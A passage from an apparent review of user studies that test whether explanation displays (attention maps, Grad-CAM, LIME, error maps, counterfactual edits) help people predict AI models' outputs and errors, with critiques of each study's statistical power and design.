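- **Confidence bars** showed the scores of Vicki's five highest-ranked answers without naming the answers. One tall bar and four short ones suggest that the model strongly favored one answer, while five similar bars suggest that it was close to a tie.
- **Attention maps** covered both the image and the words of the question. The weights they display are part of the model's own calculation.
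- **Grad-CAM** produced a different heat map of the image. It starts from the score of the model's top answer and calculates how strongly that score depends on each visual feature detected by the network. It then weights the features accordingly and adds up where they occur, which highlights the regions that supported the answer.

People who saw a display along with feedback did not do significantly better on either task than people who received only feedback. Chandrasekaran and colleagues considered two ways this comparison might miss a benefit. Feedback might already have taught people what they could learn from the displays, so other groups saw a display during the test without earlier feedback. Displays might also help people learn about the model even if they were no use later, so some groups saw them only during training. Neither group of participants did significantly better with the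 displays.

According to the 2017 preprint, people with displays even did slightly worse at predicting the model's outputs. The researchers had seen false patterns themselves while trying out the tasks, and they thought participants were also reading too much into the displays. They may be right, but the experiment was too small for a slight drop to mean much.

Participants also worked quickly, taking about ten minutes to do forward prediction for 100 images, or six seconds per image. That is enough time to glance at a heat map, but not to study how it relates to the picture and the question. The results therefore apply to quick judgments by people with little practice. A professional who used the same model every day might learn to get more from the maps.

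### Whether the displays contained useful information

To put people's scores in perspective, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had computer programs do the forward-prediction task with different kinds of information.

| Information available to the program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always "right") | 58.29% |
| Vicki's top score, with a simple threshold | 60% |
| The five highest scores | 61.43% |
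| Features of the image and question | 65% |
| The Grad-CAM map and features of the question | 73.14% |
| The scores of all 1,000 answers | 81% |

The confidence bars seem to have contained very little information about whether the model would be right. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 350 images, 50 for each of the seven questions. On a set of that size, the network given the five highest scores made only 11 more correct predictions than a program that always predicted "right." People who got feedback but saw no display did much better than this network. The bars could still have helped by exposing errors that people otherwise missed, but there was little reason to expect a large gain.

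The Grad-CAM maps look more promising. A network that used them scored eight points higher than one that used ordinary image features, and about ten points higher than people who had neither feedback nor a display. If people could have used the same information in the maps, their scores should have risen noticeably in the condition without feedback. But some of the network's accuracy may have come from the question, because Vicki found some questions harder than others. The researchers did not test a network that received only the question, so they could not settle this.

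The network that reached 81% received information that the experiment deliberately hid from people. Each of the 1,000 scores belongs to a particular answer, so the network's input showed which answer Vicki was about to give, and the network could learn, for example, that "2" was often wrong. The five bars had no labels, so the drop from 81% to 61% may be due as much to the missing labels as to the missing 995 scores.

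The comparison between people and programs is rough for other reasons too. The networks had far more training examples (about 81,000, against 50 for each person) and received exact numbers, while people saw colored maps and bars. People could usually work out the true answer from the picture, which would help them judge how difficult it was. The researchers said they drew no conclusions about the relative abilities of people and programs.

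More recent models also contain signs of failure that their confidence does not show. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions that required factual knowledge about the subject of a photograph, such as where an insect species lives. When a model recognized the subject, they tried to predict whether it would answer correctly. On their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, random guessing scored 29.6 out of 100 and the model's confidence in its answer scored 30.0. A simple classifier scored 62.7 using only the network's internal activity before the answer began. A classifier trained on the probabilities of the words in the answer scored 53.6, so these probabilities contained some useful information that a plain confidence score did not capture.

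A program may be able to predict a model's errors without access to that model. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a small classifier that predicts target models' errors from the internal activity and uncertainty of a separate model as it processes the image and question. The classifier receives nothing from the target models. Given one question that a target model answers wrongly and one that it does not, the classifier rates the first as riskier about 80% of the time. Errors can therefore be predictable largely because of the questions themselves.

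### The smallest effect the study could detect

The 2017 preprint states that two people worked on each question in each condition. With seven questions, that makes 14 people per condition for each task. The 2018 paper does not give the number of people per condition, but it describes up to 11 conditions for each of the two tasks. Dividing 280 people among 22 groups gives about 13 per group.

The papers include no power calculation, but it is possible to estimate one. For two groups of 14, the smallest true difference that a standard test would detect 80% of the time is approximately

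(1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/14) ≈ 1.06 × s,

where s is the standard deviation of people's test scores. If everyone had the same true accuracy of 75%, luck over 50 images would still produce an s of about 6 points. The real value must have been higher, because people differ in skill and some of the seven questions were probably easier than others. The table shows what follows from three possible values.

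| Standard deviation of scores | Smallest difference detectable with 14 people per group | People per group needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 points (luck alone) | 6.5 points | 24 |
| 10 points | 10.6 points | 63 |
| 15 points | 15.9 points | 142 |

The researchers judged the displays by an even less sensitive criterion, whether the groups' 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Two such intervals can overlap even when a direct test finds a significant difference. For groups of equal size and spread, the intervals separate only when the difference is about 1.4 times the smallest one a direct test would find significant. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 14 points, which is roughly the whole benefit of feedback in forward prediction.

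So the study had a good chance of detecting a display that helped as much as feedback did. It could easily have missed one that improved forward prediction by five points, although an improvement of that size would matter in practice if people used the model often. The results are compatible with a later experiment in which similar attention maps did help people when the model was wrong. They are also compatible with the first author's dissertation, *Towards natural human-AI interactions in vision and language* (Chandrasekaran, 2019), which presents evidence that explanations can help a person and a neural network work together on a shared task.

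### A larger test of attention maps

*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar comparison with a newer image model and far more judgments per condition. People without attention maps scored 57.18% over 3,300 forward predictions, and a separate group with the maps scored 56.87% over 3,000.

If all these predictions were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of the maps would run from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.1. The true interval is wider, because five people judged each image-question pair and the same person judged many pairs. But even if the five people had always agreed, the upper end would be only about five points. This is much stronger evidence against a large benefit than the Vicki studies provide, at least for people who have had no feedback.

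Ray and colleagues also found a likely reason for the result. They measured the relevance of the model's attention maps by their rank correlation with records of where people had looked to answer the same questions. People more often expected the model to succeed when its map covered relevant regions. But average relevance was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so judging the maps this way gave people almost no information about failures.

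To give a clearer warning, they trained a second network to predict when the first model would fail. It was about 70% accurate. They then applied Grad-CAM to its failure prediction to produce an "error map" of the regions that raised the predicted chance of failure. Two further groups saw error maps with new kinds of attention maps. One kind came from the part of the model whose attention best separated right answers from wrong ones, and the other from training the second network to imitate where people look.

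| Display | Overall accuracy | Right answers called right | Wrong answers called wrong | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% | 0.3 |
| Original attention maps | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% | 0.3 |
| Error maps and best-separating attention maps | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% | 0.5 |
| Error maps and human-like attention maps | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% | 0.5 |

The paper does not report d′, but values calculated from its percentages suggest that people became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The group with the best-separating maps caught 11 percentage points more of the errors than people without a display, but part of this gain came from saying "wrong" more readily, since the group also recognized fewer right answers. The overall gain of about three points would be barely statistically significant even if all the predictions were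 independent, which they were not. No group saw the new attention maps without error maps, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

People with error maps also scored about ten points below the accuracy of the network that produced the warning. They might have done better if they had been told its prediction in plain words. In 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues had similarly suggested showing people the score from their own 81%-accurate network, but neither team tested a direct warning.

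## Explanations that helped when the image model was wrong

Ordinary attention maps did not measurably help people predict the failures of Vicki, or of the newer model that Ray and colleagues tested. A study published between those two tests, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), had a more favorable result. Ninety people predicted whether a model would answer questions about images correctly, and those who saw explanations correctly predicted more of its errors.

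### The experiment

The researchers divided the participants into six groups of 15. On every trial, a participant saw a photograph and a question, predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and rated their own confidence. As feedback, the participant then saw the correct answer, the model's five highest-ranked answers with their probabilities, and a score for the model's overall confidence.

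The control group never saw an explanation. The other five groups alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks of five without. In the explanation trials, people also rated each display's helpfulness before making their prediction.

Sessions lasted up to an hour, and participants completed as many trials as they could, 10,513 in all. The researchers used 3,969 randomly chosen image-question pairs but left out yes/no and counting questions. Leaving those out should have made the model less likely to be right by chance, because it was choosing from 3,000 possible answers.

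Each explanation group had its own display:

- **Spatial attention** was an ordinary attention map of the image.
- **Editable attention** started with the same map. After making a prediction and seeing the result, the participant drew a new map by hand. The model multiplied this map into its image features, which strengthened the features in the highlighted areas, and then answered again. Participants tried to correct a wrong answer or to change a right one.
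- **Object attention** highlighted whole objects instead of patches. The technique came from Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, who used it in a game where a person questions an AI model to identify a secret image.
- **The semantic display** had three parts: boxes around the five objects with the most attention, a scene graph (a diagram of objects and their relations, such as "man holding racket"), and a short text describing the relevant regions.
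- **The combined display** showed all of these explanations.

### Better at spotting errors, or more suspicious?

People with explanations predicted more accurately overall (p = 0.0001). The gain was significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). Alipour and colleagues show the groups' average scores only in a chart. If the test simply compared trials with and without explanations, an overall p-value of 0.0001 with this many trials corresponds to a gain of roughly four percentage points.

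Alipour (2022) adds in his dissertation, *Attention-based and Causal Explanations in Computer Vision*, that the explanation groups did worse than the control group when the model was right. People who had merely become more suspicious of the model would be expected to show the same pattern, catching more errors but also rejecting more right answers. This shift in bias could even raise overall accuracy if the model was wrong about half the time, and the researchers do not state how often it was right on these questions.

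Alipour's explanation is instead that control participants completed many more trials, so by the end they had learned more about the model from feedback. In the early trials, the explanation groups were more accurate whether the model was right or wrong. If that early lead is reliable, suspicion alone cannot explain it.

The helpfulness ratings fit the pattern of bias better. People who rated an explanation as more helpful made better predictions when the model was right and worse ones when it was wrong. This is probably because people called an explanation helpful when it looked sensible, and then predicted that the model would be right. A developer who chose displays by these ratings could end up with the ones that best hide errors.

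Editable attention had a similar drawback. People who used it were more confident in their predictions than the other explanation groups, but less accurate on average. The combined display did not produce better predictions than the individual displays. In interviews, some participants said it gave them too much information, or that its explanations contradicted each other.

### Fifteen people per group

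The p-values probably overstate the evidence. The researchers used a chi-squared test, which normally treats every trial as independent, but the 4,124 control trials came from only 15 people. A few careless participants could have lowered the control group's score and made the explanations look better than they were.

The effect on the p-value depends on how much people differ in skill. Suppose that explanations raised accuracy by four points from about 60%, and that people's true accuracy varied around their group's average with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the difference between the control group and the 75 other participants is then approximately

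√(s²/15 + s²/75 + 0.24/4,124 + 0.24/6,389).

| Standard deviation of people's true accuracy | Standard error of the difference | p for a gain of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all trials independent) | 1.0 points | under 0.0001 |
| 5 points | 1.7 points | 0.02 |
| 7 points | 2.2 points | 0.07 |
| 10 points | 3.0 points | 0.18 |

Differences of five to ten points between people would be normal, so the overall gain may only reflect who took part. The result for wrong answers could be even more sensitive to this, because it depends on how readily each person says "wrong," and people may differ more in that tendency than in accuracy.

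Comparing the alternating blocks could avoid this problem, because a careless person is careless in both kinds of block. Alipour and colleagues report progress in the explanation blocks but report no statistical test of the difference between the two kinds of block.

The groups also worked at very different speeds. The last column of the table assumes that everyone used the full hour.

| Group | Trials | Trials per person | Seconds per trial |
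|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4,124 | 275 | 13 |
| Spatial attention | 1,826 | 122 | 30 |
| Object attention | 1,435 | 96 | 38 |
| Semantic display | 1,261 | 84 | 43 |
| Editable attention | 1,021 | 68 | 53 |
| Combined display | 846 | 56 | 64 |

Part of the extra time went into ratings and, in one group, drawing. But a person who studies and rates a heat map also looks at the photograph for longer, and may notice that an object is half hidden or that the question is ambiguous. A fairer control group would have rated a meaningless map, such as one made for a different question.

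### Information that the model did not produce

Some of the displays contained information from outside the model. The labels, boxes and descriptions in the semantic display came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs that people had annotated. The model's attention only determined which annotations to show. The object outlines came from a second image network that the model did not use to produce its answers. According to Alipour's dissertation, object attention helped people the most.

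Suppose the question is what a dog has in its mouth, and the display includes a box labeled "frisbee." The participant can learn the true answer from the label, which may help them judge how hard the question is. But the label would be "frisbee" even if the model had mistaken the object for a plate. In that case, the participant might assume the model had recognized the frisbee and wrongly expect it to answer correctly.

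Another weakness of the text was that the program that produced it chose descriptions partly for their relevance to the answer. If this was the model's own answer, the text could reveal it to participants, who were not supposed to see it, and the task would become closer to answer checking.

These problems can't explain the whole result if spatial attention also helped, because that display used only the model's own weights. Alipour and colleagues report higher overall accuracy in every explanation group but don't give a separate test for each group.

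*Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2021), a later experiment by an overlapping team, compared human and model information more directly. Participants saw a model's answer to a question about one photograph and predicted whether the model would correctly answer the same question about another. Before predicting, most groups also saw the model's answers to two further examples. In two groups, these examples were edited copies of the first photograph. A program had erased the region with the most attention from one copy and the region with the least from the other, and filled the gaps with plausible background. It chose the regions using records of where people had looked to answer the question for one group, and the model's own attention for the other.

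The d′ values in the table are not in the paper but follow from its percentages.

| Extra examples | Right answers called right | Wrong answers called wrong | Average of the two | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42% | 45.60% | 58.01% | 0.43 |
| Random images and questions | 78.26% | 46.30% | 62.28% | 0.69 |
| Edits guided by human attention | 73.14% | 54.48% | 63.81% | 0.73 |
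| Edits guided by the model's attention | 77.16% | 42.81% | 59.98% | 0.56 |
| Other real photographs, same question | 85.88% | 43.84% | 64.86% | 0.92 |

Seeing edits guided by human attention helped people catch about nine percentage points more errors than seeing no examples, but edits guided by the model's attention did not help. Most groups had around 280 people, each making 20 predictions, so a few unusual participants could not have caused a gap of that size.

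The human records contained no direct information about the model. They presumably led to more revealing edits, because a model that gives the same answer after the relevant object has disappeared is probably guessing. But people who saw these edits distinguished right from wrong answers only about as well as people who saw two random examples. They caught more errors mainly because they said "wrong" more often.

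### Why the earlier studies found no benefit

| | Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Alipour and colleagues | Ray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays | From the model itself | Some with outside information | Plain attention maps |
| Feedback | During training, or none | After every trial | None |
| Time per image | About 6 seconds | Up to 30–64 seconds with displays | Not reported |
| Scores split by right and wrong answers | No | Yes | Yes |
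| Effect of displays | None significant | More errors caught | None |

The split scores could explain why the 2020 result differed from the Vicki experiments. If the displays made people more suspicious, people might have caught more of Vicki's errors but also rejected more of its right answers, leaving the overall scores unchanged. The Vicki experiments were also too small to reliably detect a four-point gain.

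Neither point resolves the conflict with Ray and colleagues, who had far more data than the Vicki studies and still saw no gain when the model was wrong. Feedback might resolve it, because a participant who repeatedly sees the map, the model's answer and the correct answer together can learn that a map on the right object does not guarantee a correct answer. But some people who predicted Vicki's failures also got feedback alongside the maps and did not improve significantly, although their training was brief.

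The other possibility is that plain attention maps did not help in 2020 either, and the benefit came from displays with outside information or from slower, more careful work. The team seems to have become more cautious. Alipour also co-wrote the paper by Ray and colleagues, which lists the 2020 study among those where attention maps had not proved very helpful.

### Ranking a model's strengths

Users may benefit from knowing which kinds of question a model handles well, even if they cannot predict individual errors. *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two models. Both were best at questions about actions, followed by attributes such as color, then objects, then counting. Accuracy ranged from 81.21% on actions to 45.78% on counting for the older model, and from 88.35% to 60.14% for the newer one.

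For each model, ten people saw attention maps and ten did not. Everyone completed 25 blocks of four questions, one of each type, and after each block ranked the questions by how well the model seemed to have handled them. The researchers correlated these rankings with the model's actual order of strengths.

| Model | Final correlation without maps | Final correlation with maps | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
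| Older | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.07 |
| Newer | 0.611 | 0.921 | 0.000000037 |

The baseline groups saw the model's top five answers, their probabilities and a confidence score, and could check each answer against the picture. The test therefore measured what attention maps add for someone who already knows what the model answered, not how well people predict the answer in advance. For the older model, the maps added very little.

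The gain for the newer model is much larger, but its p-value is not credible for a comparison of two groups of ten people. It would require a t statistic of about nine, meaning the groups' averages were about four standard deviations apart. The test probably treated blocks or individual rankings as independent, even though they came from the same people.

There were also only four question types to rank. Someone who guessed from the start that counting was hard and actions were easy would score well in every block. The baseline groups for the two models differed by 0.146, three times the gain that the maps produced for the older model. Some of that difference may come from the models themselves, because the newer one was almost equally good at actions and attributes, which made its order harder to learn.

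### Explanations from models that could not see color

Testing whether explanations reveal a model's weakness is easier when the weakness is already known. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) created one by secretly giving models grayscale versions of some images, while participants always saw the images in color. The researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly with the color image and incorrectly with the grayscale one, so the missing color very likely caused each error.

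The models answered in words and could also give a written reason. In one example, a model working from a grayscale photograph said the season was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry." The model could not have seen that the trees were green. Trees usually are, so its explanation got the color right and hid the defect that the experiment was meant to expose.

One group of 80 people saw the answers alone, and another 80 saw them with explanations. Each person saw 32 items, half of them from models that had received grayscale images, and rated the system's abilities and overall competence from 1 to 5 for each item. The table gives the average ratings for the grayscale items, calculated from the published means for each model and dataset.

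| Rating of the system (grayscale items) | Answers only | Answers with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes colors | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognizes shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognizes materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Overall competence | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for color, which the models could not see. Sieker and colleagues tested individual ratings as if they were independent, but the increase is probably real because each group had 80 people and the differences were so consistent.

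People suspected a problem with color, rating it lowest of the four abilities. The gap between color and the average of the other three was slightly larger with explanations (0.37 points) than without (0.26), which Sieker and colleagues consider weak evidence that explanations helped people locate the fault. People who saw only the answers also suspected color, so the explanations can't account for all of the suspicion. Almost all the questions about computer-generated scenes mentioned colors, so a wrong answer to one of them would naturally make people doubt the model's color vision.

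Whether or not they saw explanations, people correctly marked the grayscale answers as wrong in about 90% of judgments. Those who saw explanations noticed that they did not match the pictures and rated them poorly for it. They still gave the system more credit than people who saw the same wrong answers without explanations, perhaps because the explanations were fluent and often named real objects.

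Sieker and colleagues' results for the color images do not support their conclusion that explanations make a system look more competent regardless of how well it performs. With full color, when every answer was right, the average competence rating was lower with explanations (4.29) than without (4.48), mostly because people disliked one model's explanations. Explanations narrowed the gap in perceived competence between working and defective systems from about 2.8 points to 2.2.

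People had little chance to diagnose the defect over time, because each person saw a mixture of models, with and without color, without being told which was which. Anyone who concluded from a few errors that "the AI" was colorblind would soon have seen it answer other color questions correctly. A person who used a single colorblind model for an hour, with feedback, might have worked out what was wrong, with or without its explanations.

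## Predicting a model's output and noticing its mistakes

Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations help people predict the outputs of models that classify text or tables instead of images. One classifier labeled excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, with about 81% accuracy. The other used records about individuals to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, with about 83% accuracy. Participants predicted each classifier's output, which is close to predicting whether it was right because there were only two possible labels.

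### Measuring the same people before and after

The first of two tests had four phases:

1. People studied 16 examples with the true label and the classifier's output, but no explanations.
2. They predicted the classifier's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They returned to the 16 examples, which now came with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again, still without explanations of those inputs.

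In the second, counterfactual test, people saw each original input with its true label and the classifier's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They made this prediction first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

Hase and Bansal balanced right and wrong outputs in the first test and made sure that half of the edits in the counterfactual test changed the output. Participants had to answer every item. If they could skip items, a method whose explanations covered only a few inputs might look better than it was.

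The study compared each person's predictions with and without explanations, but no group repeated the predictions without ever seeing explanations, so any improvement could be partly due to practice.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. After excluding three people and testing ten others a second time, Hase and Bansal had 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

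### Two significant results among twenty

The study compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and a prototype method. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. People then see the five words or facts with the most influence, and their weights. The prototype method uses a different classifier, which compares each input with a set of learned typical cases and gives it the label of the closest one. People then see that case and the features that made it similar.

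Of the other methods, Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output, and the decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that would reverse the output. The composite display combined all four methods.

The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The first two columns divide the responses by type of data, and the last two divide the same responses by type of test.

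| Method | Text | Tables | New inputs | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | **+11.25** | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +1.71 | +5.01 | +0.86 | +5.66 |
| Prototype | +3.68 | +1.68 | −2.64 | **+9.53** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 | +5.27 | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | +3.80 | +0.33 | −2.07 | +7.36 |

Only LIME with tables (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) had statistically significant results, shown in bold. The 95% margins of error ranged from about 8 to 13 points, so most of the other changes could reflect a moderate gain, a moderate loss or no effect.

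Two p-values below 0.05 are weak evidence when there are 20 comparisons. If no method had any effect and the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce one such result on average, and two or more about 26% of the time. The comparisons are not independent, because every response counts once in each half of the table. But even a standard correction for only the ten comparisons in one half would require a p-value below 0.005, and neither result is that low.

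The small number of people is another problem. Most combinations of method and data had only three or four tests. Hase and Bansal allowed for differences between people when they calculated the margins, but three or four people are too few to estimate those differences well.

The pattern across methods may be more informative than either significant result. All five methods had a positive estimate in the counterfactual test, with an average gain of about 6 points. The margin on that average would be about 4 points if the five estimates were independent. In the test with new inputs, the average was close to zero. A reader would also think of this comparison only after seeing the results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

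A plausible reason for such a difference is that people in the counterfactual test had the explanation in front of them when they made their prediction. In the other test, they had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, which some said was difficult.

One counterfactual item began with the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment," which LIME had marked as the main reasons for the positive output, so a person could infer that the output would stay positive. Among people who saw LIME or prototype explanations, five of six got this item right, up from three of six before.

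Hong and Roth later used the same before-and-after format with explanations written by language models. They also found that people were better at predicting the models' answers to altered questions when they had the explanations, although the size of the gain depended on how the researchers altered the questions.

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system reached its output. LIME and the composite display got the highest ratings, but ratings did not predict success. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The data cannot exclude a modest relationship, but they don't support choosing explanations by their ratings. Clarity ratings were also a poor guide to prediction in the 2018 comparison of modular and non-modular networks.

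### The dispute over leakage

If explanations help mainly when people can see them beside the test item, researchers have to decide whether that help is legitimate. An explanation "leaks" when a person can work out the model's output from it without understanding why the model produced that output. Hase and Bansal criticized earlier studies, including Chandrasekaran and colleagues', for explaining the same items people were tested on.

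*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) argues for withholding explanations while people are tested on predicting a model's outputs. It describes a scheme that highlights the first word of a text when the output is 0 and the second word when it is 1. Anyone who learned this code could predict every output while knowing nothing about the model's reasons. Genuine explanations can also reveal the output, so a high score on a test that shows explanations doesn't tell us whether they are good or merely encode the output.

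Their alternative is like having a student study past admissions decisions along with the committee's reasons. If the reasons are informative, the student should get better at predicting decisions on new applications, for which the committee has not yet given reasons.

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, take nearly the opposite view. They treat an explanation as a message from an explainer to a layperson, and measure its quality by how often the layperson can recover the model's output from it.

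Treviso and Martins try to prevent an explainer and a layperson trained together from inventing a code. Messages may contain only words from the text, and the trained explainer may not use very common words such as "the," which would make convenient signals. They also hide the model's output from the explainer much of the time during training.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a compromise. They point out that good explanations usually leak the answer. They estimate that explanations written by people did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. For example, if someone explains a choice by saying that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted, the choice was probably "exhaustion."

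Their measure separates explanations that leak the output from those that don't. An explanation leaks if a simulator, in their case a language model, can recover the output from it without seeing the input. They calculate how much the explanations in each group improve prediction, then average the two gains. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and improve accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 improve it by 2. The ordinary average gain is 24.4 points, and the adjusted gain is 16. This reduces the influence of leakage but does not remove it, because the leaking explanations still have half the weight.

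The two sides are partly answering different questions. A student who will apply next year needs to understand the committee's general habits, so it makes sense to test the student without explanations. An official hearing an appeal needs the reasons for one particular decision, so the official's test should include them.

Intermediate outputs are usually more like the second case. A person using a modular network can see its attention maps for the question being asked. If the last map highlights four cubes and the person can see only three, they can notice the error before the answer appears. This shouldn't count as cheating, because catching such errors is one of the main reasons to display the map.

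However, a test in which the display reveals the model's answer comes close to answer checking. People may do well because they see that answer and already know the right one, in which case the answer alone would have helped them just as much. Researchers could check for this by adding a group that sees only the answer and by using questions that people cannot easily answer themselves. A display that helped people catch more errors than the answer alone would be useful even if it revealed the answer.

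Researchers have not settled the matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, published in November 2026, still cites the risk of leakage as a reason to test its software agents only with explanations that highlight parts of the input.

### Learning to change an output without learning to predict it

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) withheld explanations during the test but gave people much more practice. Their 173 participants worked with classifiers that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are about 60% accurate at this task, while the two classifiers were 88% and 90% accurate, so participants could not rely on their own judgment.

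For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's output. They then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence in that output, without changing the guest's experience of the hotel, and saw the effect of each edit within seconds. In the 20 training reviews, most groups also saw explanations after guessing. A test review without explanations followed every two training reviews, so participants did not have to remember what they had learned for long.

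One classifier was a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, and the other was BERT, a neural language model. Some BERT groups saw explanations from LIME or integrated gradients, which both score each word's influence on a single output. Others saw word weights from a linear model that the researchers had trained to imitate BERT, and one of these groups also saw a list of the 20 strongest "cue words" for each class.

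| Classifier and explanation | Outputs predicted correctly | Drop in confidence (test) | Outputs reversed (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Linear, word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| BERT, imitator's word weights | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
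| BERT, imitator's weights and cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's predictions, even for the linear model, which researchers often consider interpretable by nature. Each group had only about 25 people, so gains of around five points remain possible.

The cue words clearly helped with editing. After adjusting for differences between sets of reviews, Arora and colleagues estimated that people with the list of cue words lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than people without explanations did (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). Word weights for the linear model had a much smaller benefit of 2.9 points, with an interval that just included zero.

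People can use a cue word without knowing how BERT weighs it against the other words in a review. They need to judge the combined effect of all the words to predict an output, but only need to find a few that matter to reverse it. About one edit in five used items from the list, which some participants may simply have remembered.

The editing task also differs from noticing errors. BERT was right about 90% of the time, so most successful edits presumably turned a correct output into a wrong one. The participants had learned how to make the classifier fail, but there is no evidence that they could tell when it would fail on unedited inputs.

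### Explanations that are partly wrong

People might also fail to benefit because the explanations are inaccurate. Researchers can rarely check this with a real model because they do not know the true reasons for its outputs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing an AI whose rule they knew.

The 200 participants saw wavy lines with a heat map on top. The simulated AI put a line in class A if a certain stretch contained a peak and in class B if it contained a valley. That stretch was in a different place on each line, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A fully correct heat map covered the whole stretch. For other groups, the researchers shifted the map sideways so it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of the stretch.

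This design also deals with leakage. People saw the heat map during the test, but it showed only where to look, so they still had to examine the line and know what a peak or valley meant.

Participants made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without it. Cohen's d in the table is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Heat map correctness | Average accuracy | Difference from 100%, in points (95% interval) | Cohen's d |
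|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | | |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | −0.31 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | −0.76 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | −0.87 |

People did need fairly accurate explanations. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold, because people's accuracy did not fall much further once the explanations' correctness was down to 70%. A simpler reading is that people's accuracy was by then almost down to the 50% expected from guessing and could not fall much further. It fell by about the same amount when correctness dropped from 100% to 85% as when it dropped from 85% to 70%.

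Many participants stayed near chance even when the heat maps explaining the AI were fully correct. In that group, 23 of 51 participants scored at least 80%, but only 12 of those 23 could describe the AI's rule. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words, or may have learned a visual habit that happened to work.

People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With 55% correct heat maps, 37% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although as a group they did barely better than guessing.

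The simulated AI never made a mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether people who understood its rule would have noticed one.

### When a predictable model makes a large mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) measured both how well people predicted a model's output and how they responded to its errors. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its prices. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but the researchers chose the apartments and rounded the prices so that both versions gave the same price in nearly every case. Differences between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

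The two-fact formula was simple enough to work out by hand:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

In the first experiment, people predicted the model's price for each apartment, saw its actual output, and then estimated what the apartment had sold for. As expected, people who saw the two-fact formula predicted the model's price best (p < 0.001), and people who saw the eight-fact formula predicted it worst. This fits *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), in which 1,000 people worked through supposedly interpretable models and their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

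The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, which is an obvious flaw. To exploit it, the researchers invented a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet. The model valued it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which was far too high. People who saw a formula could have noticed why, but they stayed closer to the model's price than people who did not see a formula.

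| Experiment | Participants | What people did before their final estimate | Effect of seeing the formula on correction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Predicted the model's price | Less correction (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices cut to a tenth | Less correction (p < 0.001) |
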